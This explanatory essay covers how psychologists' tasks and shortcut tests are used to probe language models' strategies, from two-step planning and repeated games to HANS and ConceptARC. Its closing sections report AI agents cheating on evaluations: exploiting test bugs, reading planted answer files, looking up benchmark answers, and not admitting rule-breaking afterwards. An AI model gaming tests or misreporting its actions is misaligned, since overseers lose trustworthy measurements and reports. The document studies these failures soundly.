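Another experiment estimates how a player learns from slot machines. The statistical model assumes that the player holds an expected value for each machine and adjusts it after every result:

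change in value = α × (reward − expected value)

The learning rate α can differ for good and bad surprises. If a machine's expected value is 0.5, a payout of 1 raises it to 0.7 when α is 0.4, and a payout of 0 lowers it to 0.45 when α is 0.1. The difference between the two rates, here 0.3, measures optimism bias. People usually learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found this bias to be very strong in almost all the well-known models. The remaining experiments measure planning, exploration, willingness to wait for money, risk-taking, and how well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy.

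### Repeating a success or planning ahead

In the two-step task, a player looks for treasure on two planets. The player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, and the ship lands on the chosen planet 70% of the time and on the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens to trade with, receives either treasure or junk, and starts again.

A player's choices reveal its strategy after a ship lands on the wrong planet. Suppose the player boards the ship for Y, lands on X and finds treasure. A player that only repeats rewarded moves will tend to board the ship for Y again, while a player that plans ahead will tend to switch to the ship for X, because it is more likely to return there. Psychologists call the first approach model-free learning and the second model-based learning, where the "model" is the player's knowledge of where each ship usually goes.

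The table gives illustrative probabilities that each player boards the same ship again.

| Result of the last journey | Repeats rewarded moves | Plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure by the common route | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Treasure by the rare route | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Junk by the common route | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Junk by the rare route | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average of the four cases | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both players repeat their choice 60% of the time, so that figure can't distinguish them. It stays at 60% even after accounting for the common route being more frequent, if treasure turns up on half of all journeys. A researcher can tell the players apart by testing whether the effect of a reward depends on the route. The interaction, which measures this dependence, is (0.8 − 0.8) − (0.4 − 0.4) = 0 for the player that repeats rewarded moves and (0.8 − 0.4) − (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.8 for the planner.

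Coda-Forno and colleagues estimated this interaction with a regression:

chance of staying = β₀ + β₁ · reward + β₂ · common + β₃ · (reward × common)

Reward and common are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and β₃ measures planning. The design gives both kinds of player the same amount of treasure on average, so the amount is a poor guide to strategy. An intermediate value of β₃ is ambiguous. A player that mixes the two approaches equally on every journey would stay with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, giving an interaction of 0.4. Averaging a pure planner's sessions with a pure repeater's would also give 0.4.

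The commercial models that could handle the task planned at least as much as people did, and GPT-4 planned considerably more. Across all 35 models, larger ones had higher planning scores. Coda-Forno and colleagues observed that models with better performance scores also tended to plan more, which is a little surprising because both strategies earn equal rewards. Perhaps the weakest models followed neither strategy and chose more or less at random.

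The planning score also depended on the instructions. Asking five of the models to reason step by step before answering raised the score by 65% on average. Asking them to identify the relevant principles first raised it by 119%. The same instructions improved accuracy on the urn puzzle by 9% and 3%.

A high score doesn't prove that a model works out where each ship leads. A fixed rule could produce the planner's column: stay after treasure if the ship landed where it was supposed to, stay after junk if it didn't, and otherwise switch. Psychologists published the task in 2011, so a model may have read about the planner's pattern. A tester could check whether the model is planning by changing the ships partway through so that each usually lands on the other planet. A planner that noticed the change would adjust its choices, while the fixed rule would start sending the player to the wrong planet.

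More recent results confirm that a model can earn a high reward with a low planning score, or the reverse. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiments on Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer either directly or after a long stretch of reasoning. Answering directly, the 32-billion-parameter version earned no more treasure than random choice would (−0.004), yet its planning score was three times the human average (3.05). When the 8-billion version made each decision by a majority vote of 20 answers, its reward rose from −0.004 to 0.98, close to the human average, while its planning score fell from 0.84 to −0.08. Each result comes from one session of about 25 journeys, of which only seven or eight would take the rare route, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

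### Exploration without a higher score

The horizon task measures whether a player gives up immediate reward to gain information. The player sees four results from two slot machines and then makes either one choice or six. Suppose machine F has paid $40, $44 and $42, and machine J has paid $38 once. F is the better bet if the player has only one choice, but J is worth trying if the player has six, because a single result is weak evidence. If J pays $50 on average, a player who discovers this early can gain about $8 on each later choice.

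A player who chooses J more often when six choices remain than when only one does is showing directed exploration, which means seeking out the option it knows less about. Researchers need the one-choice game for comparison because a careless player might pick J just as often in both. Other rounds show two results from each machine, so neither offers more to learn. A player who picks the machine with the lower average more often when six choices remain is exploring at random. In both kinds of round, researchers look only at the first free choice, since later ones depend on what the player has just learned.

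Of the seven well-known models that Coda-Forno and colleagues examined closely, all but Google's text-bison earned more than people did. LLaMA-2-70-chat explored at random more than people do, but the other models explored little and mostly chose the machine that had paid better so far. This probably works well because four free results are often enough to show which machine is better. Someone who saw only the earnings might mistakenly conclude that the models balanced exploration and reward better than people.

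The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed the same pattern. Without extended reasoning, its earnings beat random play by about twice as much as the average person's did, but its directed exploration was below that of random choice (−1.13). Javadov and colleagues also tested a procedure that makes the model examine a question from several angles before answering. This raised directed exploration in the 8-billion version from 0.12 to 1.36, but the 32-billion version stayed below random. Prompting can evidently change how a model explores, but the same procedure doesn't work on every model.

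### Opposite attitudes to risk with the same score

In the balloon task, each successful pump adds a point, and the player can stop at any time and keep the points. If the balloon bursts, the player loses everything earned from it. Three types of balloon start with different chances of bursting, from 1 in 128 to 1 in 8, and the chance rises with every pump.

Suppose the riskiest type bursts with probability 1/8 on the first pump, 1/7 on the second, 1/6 on the third and so on. A player who plans to stop after two pumps succeeds 75% of the time and one who plans to stop after six succeeds 25% of the time, but both earn 1.5 points on average. The best plan is to stop after four, which earns an average of 2. A player who never pumps or never stops gets nothing.

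The models either took no risks at all or pumped until the balloon burst. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version had the same performance score despite opposite attitudes to risk. Psychologists normally count a player's pumps only on balloons that don't burst. A player who never stops pumping bursts every balloon, so Coda-Forno and colleagues counted all attempts to pump.

Extreme behaviour might also come from a bias toward one digit. The prompt asked for 1 to skip and 0 to inflate, so a model that tends to output 0 regardless of the question would appear to take large risks. The researchers shuffled the letters that identified the balloons, but they don't describe swapping the two digits. Until someone swaps them, a constant answer is weak evidence about risk-taking. The same doubt applies to their finding that commercial models took more risks than open ones. This surprised them because they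 had expected hidden instructions to make commercial models more cautious.

The chat version of LLaMA-2-70 is the original model with further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The two versions had fairly similar performance scores on all the tasks, but they differed markedly in risk-taking, random exploration and willingness to wait for money. Further training can therefore change how a model behaves without changing its scores much. Across all the models, those with RLHF were on average 11.7% closer to the human profile of ten metrics, but most still differed from people on most of the metrics.

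### Strategies in repeated games

Repeated games offer another way to identify strategies, because theorists have already described many of the candidates. A grim trigger player cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise switches. All three strategies in the table start with cooperation, and each later move depends on the previous round.

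| Previous round | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The player cooperated and its partner defected | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| The player defected and its partner cooperated | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Both defected | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

The top two rows can't distinguish the strategies, so a useful opponent has to produce the situations in the bottom two. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) wrote a partner that defects in the first round and cooperates in the remaining nine. Against this partner, tit for tat returns to cooperating in round three, while grim trigger keeps defecting. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. The result held when the researchers reordered the options, renamed them, or described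 the payoffs as points, dollars or coins.

GPT-4's moves fitted grim trigger, but GPT-4 might instead have failed to notice that its partner had become cooperative. It might also have been pursuing its own score, since a purely self-interested player has reason to defect when it knows that the game lasts ten rounds. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly what its partner would do, it defected in every round, including the first, where grim trigger would have cooperated. Ignorance of the partner's plan therefore can't explain the lack of forgiveness, and self-interest describes GPT-4's play better than grim trigger does.

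A different hint had the opposite effect. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round three, as tit for tat would. A researcher who had used only this prompt would have called GPT-4 forgiving. People are also more forgiving when they know their partners can make mistakes.

In the same study, GPT-4 played Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which both players gain if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often settle on taking turns. GPT-4 failed to take turns with a partner that did, even though it could predict the partner's moves. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing. If they had looked only at its choices, they might have concluded that it didn't understand that its partner was taking turns.

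Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments alongside ten classic strategies, using the same payoffs as the ten-round example at the start. Nobody knew when a match would end, because it stopped after each round with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, up to a maximum of 30 rounds. Strategies that scored well gained more copies in the next phase of the tournament. The models were mostly small and cheap, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They made almost 32,000 decisions in total.

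The models from different companies had recognisable styles, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call strategic fingerprints. Google's exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating, even when hostile opponents made this ruinous. Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation, both after being exploited and after gaining from its own defection. It was more cooperative than OpenAI's model but still beat it head to head. Each main tournament setting ran only once, so the patterns in thousands of moves are firmer evidence than which strategy won. The 75% setting also reveals little about strategy, since three-quarters of its matches end before either player can respond to the other's moves.

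Each model also wrote a short rationale before it moved. Payne and Alloui-Cros take these texts as evidence that the models reason about how long the match will last and what kind of opponent they face. One of their examples suggests some caution. Gemini was playing against generous tit for tat, a variant that occasionally forgives a defection. Before its fourth move, Gemini wrote that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, judged it likely to defect again, and defected. Under that strategy, both of the opponent's defections must have been replies to Gemini's own. The rationale shows some attention to the opponent but leaves out this connection, which mattered most for identifying the opponent's strategy.

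These findings don't establish a consistent character for any company's models. GPT-4 was unforgiving in games of known length, while the smaller OpenAI models were highly cooperative in games of uncertain length. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models cooperated more than people overall, but their strategies varied somewhat even in the same game with the same instructions. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that a prompt praising defection would probably bias the results heavily. Any report of a strategy inferred from a game should therefore include the prompt, the opponents and the rule for ending the match.

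### Comparing errors as well as effects

Studies of this kind often test whether a model shows the same effect as people, such as making more mistakes when a task contains a distraction. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes more closely. The researchers adapted 13 psychological tasks as text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The models came from 23 families and had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers used human results from an earlier study.

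In one task, the 2-back version of the n-back, a participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a nearby position but not the right one. Both people and models accept lures more often than ordinary wrong letters, so they would look alike if we tested only for that difference. But people accept 7.1% of ordinary wrong letters, while the models accepted 32.8% on average. This excess of 25.7 percentage points (95% interval 15.9 to 34.1) appeared in 39 of the 54 models.

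The models also barely distinguished correct matches from lures. Their acceptance rates for the two differed by 0.048, compared with 0.367 for people. Only three models showed a larger difference than people did, and all three reason at length before answering. Even among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, seven had more false alarms than people.

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. Their accuracy fell from 0.976 when the word and the ink agreed to 0.925 when they conflicted, while the models' accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.555. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Larger models did better on this task. The accuracy of the nine largest fell only 0.043 more than people's, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.142, so they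 may not differ from people.

Hou and colleagues also asked the models to classify strings of letters by a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer. People can use such bets to express confidence. But 37 of the 54 models placed the same bet every time, and 29 of those always bet one sweet. Google's Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but still bet one sweet every time.

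Most of the constant betting came from a preference for one option's label and had little to do with confidence. The researchers found this by labelling the bets A and B and then swapping the labels. Of the 51 models in this rerun, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Only seven reliably switched letters to follow the amount. Without this test, a psychologist might have taken constant low bets for caution or a lack of self-knowledge.

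The models' stated confidence was also less informative than people's. On general-knowledge questions, the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one was 0.714 for people and 0.573 for the models, where 0.5 means that confidence is useless as a guide. The probabilities that the models assigned to the two possible answers were much more informative, at 0.763 for the 41 models where the researchers could measure them well. Those models contained information about their likely errors that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

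### Do the human categories fit?

Psychologists group tasks into categories such as working memory and cognitive control. If those categories also describe language models, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should help predict its score on a third, beyond what its general level predicts. Hou and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model family at a time. They predicted that family's score on each task from its general level on the other 12 tasks, then added its average on tasks in the same category as a second predictor.

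The categories reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with an interval from a 5.9% increase to a 6.0% reduction. Of all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well. Grouping the tasks by type of answer or by their observed correlations gave no reliable improvement either.

To check whether the failure meant only that the test was too weak to find a real structure, the researchers simulated scores with groupings about as strong as those in one set of human data. In 97 of 100 simulations, the correct grouping matched or beat at least 95% of the alternatives, so a pattern that strong would probably have stood out. However, the reduction in error was clearly above zero in only 26 of the simulations, so a small benefit remains possible. The result covers these 13 text tasks and doesn't show that models lack working memory or control, but it does mean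 that describing a model's n-back score as a measure of working memory requires further evidence.

A general dimension accounted for the most variance in the data (39%) and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. But on seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average, and larger models weren't consistently closer to it.

### What changes when a human task becomes text

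Part of the difference between people and models comes from the tasks themselves. A person doing the n-back has to keep recent letters in mind while new ones replace them, whereas a language model can look back at the earlier letters in its prompt. The table shows how Hou and colleagues changed four of the tasks and gives the average results.

| Measure | People | Models | Change in the text version |
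|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary letters in the 2-back | 0.071 | 0.328 | Earlier letters stay visible, with no time limit |
| Rise in Stroop errors when word and colour conflict | 0.051 | 0.371 | A written label replaces coloured ink, with no time limit |
| Accuracy at repeating digits forwards minus backwards | 0.047 | 0.419 | The digits stay visible |
| Words gained in each round of list learning | 1.549 | −0.287 | The word list stays visible |

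The last row would be badly misleading as a measure of learning, because the models were copying the list from their prompt. They recalled 13.5 of 16 words after the first round and then got slightly worse, while people recalled 7.2 and improved with repetition. Similarly, a model can repeat a long string of digits without having a large memory, and limited memory is unlikely to be the reason it fails to reverse a short one.

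In the Stroop task, people have trouble naming a colour because reading is so practised that the word interferes. The text version loses this source of conflict because both the word and the colour are written down, and the model has to select the right one. The text version also has no reaction times, which are major evidence in the human experiment. A large Stroop effect in a model may only show that it picked the wrong piece of text.

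Nobody gave the text versions to people, so Hou and colleagues can't separate the effect of the new format from the difference between people and models. Testing people on the same text would help, since they too might make different errors when they can see the whole history. Closed commercial models, which the study didn't include, might also behave differently.

### Why a human-like effect does not establish a human-like process

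One could reply that matching people on a single effect proves little, but matching them across hundreds of experiments would be hard to explain as a coincidence. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments on everyday reasoning into a common format and tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. For each experiment, they measured how well a model's average answers followed the human averages.

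The best model reached an average R² of 0.59 on text experiments, against a ceiling of 0.93 estimated from how well one half of the participants predicted the other. On video, the best result was 0.43 against a ceiling of 0.92. Larger models generally matched people better, but the fit improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding.

The evidence doesn't suggest that the models were less human-like because they reasoned better. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Poor human data don't convincingly explain the gap either. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, the new human averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, while Gemini's matched them with an R² of 0.62. The collection leaves out repeated games and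 tasks in which each situation depends on earlier choices, so it has no equivalent of the two-step or balloon task.

Agreement can also come from knowledge about people. Wu and colleagues asked models to write down a distribution of responses because repeated answers from one model varied too little to resemble the spread of opinion in a human group. A model that does this well may have an accurate picture of how people differ, but that doesn't mean it reaches its own answers as people do.

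*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of the same name that comes much closer to human behaviour. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On new participants, it assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for statistical models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks.

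Centaur could also generate human-like sessions by itself. In the horizon task, it showed about as much directed exploration as people do. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players repeated rewarded moves, some planned and others did both, as in a human population. It still predicted people's choices well in a version of the task that wasn't in its training data, where magic carpets replaced the spaceships, so it hadn't just memorised a set of prompts.

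Training rewarded Centaur only for predicting what a person would choose. A person may try the unfamiliar slot machine to find out what it pays, while Centaur may choose it because people with similar histories usually do. Both reasons produce the same exploration score, so researchers can't distinguish them by recording only choices in that situation.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than the original Llama's did. This suggests that Centaur represents some of the same information as the human brain, such as where the ship landed and whether it found treasure. However, two systems can represent the same information and use it differently, so the result is weaker evidence that Centaur uses this information the way people do.

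The best behavioural evidence about how a model chooses comes from changing something that should affect its choices under one explanation but not another. Researchers did this for confidence by swapping the labels on the bets, and for forgiveness by telling GPT-4 its partner's plan. Even when such a test identifies a strategy, that strategy may not matter outside the experiment. People's behaviour in the balloon task correlates with the risks they report taking in real life, but Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that their tasks predict what language models do elsewhere.

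## Can a right answer come from the wrong method?

Psychologists designed the two-step task so that planning and repetition earn the same reward, but an ordinary test can give two methods the same score by accident. For example, a pupil who notices that the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct can pass without knowing the subject, but will do badly on an exam whose options are all the same length. The pupil has found a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test items but fails elsewhere. Language models easily pick up statistical patterns of this kind, and their scores on the original test can't show whether they have.

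### Judging sentences by their words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first guarantees that the second is true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using a shortcut they called the lexical overlap heuristic, which is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first.

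| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No | Yes |

The shortcut ignores who paid whom, but it worked well on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that researchers used for both training and testing. Among the training pairs with complete overlap, the correct answer was yes in 2,158 cases and no in 261, so the shortcut was right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a model could handle those with a second shortcut based on words like "not" and still keep the first.

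McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test where the shortcut gives the right answer on only half the items. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, covering lexical overlap and two narrower versions of it. Google's BERT, the best of the four models they tested, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the shortcut was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object.

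A model that always answers yes gets 50% on HANS, the same as one that guesses. The evaluator can tell them apart only by scoring the items where the answer is yes separately from those where it is no. Online participants averaged 76% on a sample of the items, with 75% on the yes items and 77% on the no items. They found the sentences hard, but their errors didn't follow the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 extra sentence pairs like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then did very well on HANS. Its judgments of these sentences had changed a lot, but its score on MNLI, the ordinary test, rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

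But the extra training didn't always produce the intended method. When the researchers left out passive sentences for which the answer was yes, BERT got all of those wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut from the remaining examples, which was to answer no to any passive sentence. Other research suggested that BERT could already distinguish a subject from an object, so McCoy and colleagues put most of the blame on the training data, MNLI, which did little to encourage BERT to use that distinction.

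### Correct puzzles with unintended rules

A test like HANS works only if researchers guess the shortcut beforehand. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to state the rules behind their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

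The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The digits 0 to 9 stood for colours in the text version, and the models saw images in the visual version. For comparison, the researchers used answers and rules from people who had seen the puzzles as images in an earlier study.

A rule counted as intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted all the examples without capturing that idea, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. Four annotators independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average.

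In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only by coincidence, because the numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 27.6% |
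| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 18.6% |
| People, images | 73% | 7.3% |

The models in the table could also run Python code. Multiplying o3's accuracy by its share of intended rules gives about 55% of puzzles solved in the intended way. The figure for people is between 54% and 68%, because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers. Although o3 is slightly more accurate than people, ranking by intended solutions could well reverse the order.

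People might also use number tricks if they saw digits instead of colours, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score shows human-like abstraction. That answers the objection for the models' scores, but the comparison with people remains uncertain until someone tests people on the text version.

An unintended rule can fit all the examples the solver has seen, and may also pass further tests. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids. It would fail on a new grid where the bottom shape was fully visible and another shape filled less of its bounding box, so testing more items of the same kind won't necessarily expose a shortcut.

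### When accuracy understates what a model has grasped

The visual version produced the opposite error. o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%, and Claude's were 6.9% and 14.4%.

The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. Such visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model could work out that it should remove the top and bottom objects and still fail because its grid had one row too many. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the model couldn't reason about the puzzle, when its main problem was reading the picture.

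Formatting rules can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In the text version without Python, Claude scored 60.2% under the official rules, which require a particular layout. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids in other layouts, its score rose to 72.5%. The change made little difference for most other models.

### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule the model gave with it. It did in more than 90% of cases for every model, and in 98% for o3 with text, so the rules were generally related to the answers. But a model could reach an answer one way and then write a rule that fits it. A match is better evidence that the model used its stated rule when that rule leads to an unusual wrong answer, because a different method would be unlikely to produce the same mistake.

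A model may also have no fixed method for a given puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids. Accuracy and the overall mix of rules stayed fairly stable, but the rule for a particular grid fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. So we can say how often a model tends to use unintended rules, but one run doesn't establish how it solves a particular puzzle.

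Models' accounts of their own methods have proved unreliable in other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models that tried to break the rules did not consistently admit it when asked. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

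The models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while working, was also an unreliable record. It often omitted the forbidden action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A model's account of breaking rules may be less reliable than its account of solving a grid puzzle, so AISI's results don't invalidate the ConceptARC study. But they show why researchers should check a model's stated method against other evidence.

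One check is to change the feature that a shortcut depends on while keeping the intended rule the same. Beger and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two harder sets of grid puzzles, by replacing the digits with symbols such as ! and ?. A solver that reasons about shapes and colours should find the puzzles just as easy after the change, but GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

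The drop shows that the model's success depended partly on the digits, but not why. GPT-5.2 may have used tricks based on the order of the numbers, or it may have had more trouble keeping track of unfamiliar symbols. A tester could separate these explanations by keeping the digits and changing which colour each one stands for. That would disrupt any tricks based on number order without making the puzzle look unfamiliar. Beger and colleagues describe their own experiment as preliminary.

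Another check is to test whether a model can apply the same rule to more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and gave them to open-weight models. The highest average accuracy was 63%, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model with 63% accuracy either fully understood a puzzle or failed it completely, it would solve all ten grids in 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of them. The actual results lie between these extremes, so the models often solved some of a puzzle's grids and missed others. An unintended rule that works on only some grids would have this effect, and so would careless copying, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer incorrect.

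Mondorf and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the models. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar internal activity even when their rules were quite different. Puzzles about the same broader idea, such as inside and outside, were less clearly grouped. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's descriptions of itself but, as with Centaur, it shows more clearly what information a model represents than how the model uses it.

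### Cheating and the time horizon

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, may also get a right answer by finding it somewhere instead of working it out, or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Evaluators call this cheating or reward hacking. Unlike BERT's shortcut, which broke no rule, cheating violates the task's instructions or its obvious purpose. Both can earn a model credit for an ability it hasn't shown.

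In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cheating disrupted the measurement. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can estimate the length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

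METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies forbidden in the task. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR's estimate for the model then depended mainly on how those runs were scored.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
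|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

The scoring rule can have a large effect on the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the time horizon is probably below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon must be longer than eight hours. Discarding the four cheating runs leaves four successes out of six, or 67%, which also suggests a longer horizon but rests on less evidence.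 If these are the longest tasks in the test, any estimate above eight hours comes from extending a trend beyond the data.

Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated depends on a guess about what it would have done otherwise. METR's standard practice is to count these runs as failures, which assumes the model would have failed, although it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes the remaining runs are representative, but if a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds difficult, the remaining tasks will be too easy. In METR's case, discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

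All three rules also depend on detecting cheating, because they count a run with undetected cheating as an honest success. Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could therefore be too high. METR turned to benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities for its overall judgment. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

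If a model cheats on a task, evaluators can remove the opportunity to cheat and run the task again. This is more informative than rescoring the original run, which can't show how the model would have done without cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a case in which the company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Even with one site blocked, a model may still find answers elsewhere.

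### Measuring how often agents cheat

METR had to deal with cheating because it interfered with measuring capability. Researchers can also study cheating as a propensity. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety with ten categories of work, including mathematics, biology, programming and board games.

In most of the tasks, an agent gets a difficult assignment to complete independently and a planted clue to material an honest worker would leave alone. For example, the agent may have to work out where a photograph was taken, while a clue points to a file with the answer. Trying to read the answer counts as cheating even if the attempt fails, but noticing the clue doesn't.

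The context matters because looking things up is often legitimate. An agent that consults a published proof may be doing its job well if the user just wants the proof, but not if the user is assessing whether it can write one. Phan and colleagues therefore describe situations such as a job interview or a competition. They avoid listing every forbidden action, because the agent could infer from the list what the test is about. They also try to make success seem possible, since an agent might reasonably try to repair a task that is plainly broken.

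Depending on the task, either another language model reads the full record and decides whether the agent tried to cheat, or a program classifies the recorded actions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), an independent study, gives some support for using a language model as the judge. It compared such judgments with human review of programming tasks and found them highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests of the agents' code improved detection only slightly.

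Overall CheatBench scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The table gives overall scores for five of the nine agents and their results in four of the ten categories.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Office work | Board games | Software repair | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 100% | 2% | 10% | 46% |
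| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

A model's overall cheating score doesn't show how often it will cheat on a particular kind of work. Opus 5.5 scored 11% overall, but it tried to cheat in 62% of the mathematical research tasks and never in five of the other categories, so mathematics accounts for more than half of its total. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall score but behave differently in office work and board games. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* nevertheless presents the overall scores as cheating probabilities and calls Opus 5.5 the most trustworthy model.

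The overall score averages several kinds of measurement, much as a capability index does, so it isn't strictly a frequency. For sycophancy, one of the ten categories, Phan and colleagues measure how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views or interests. In software repair, they count a task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt.

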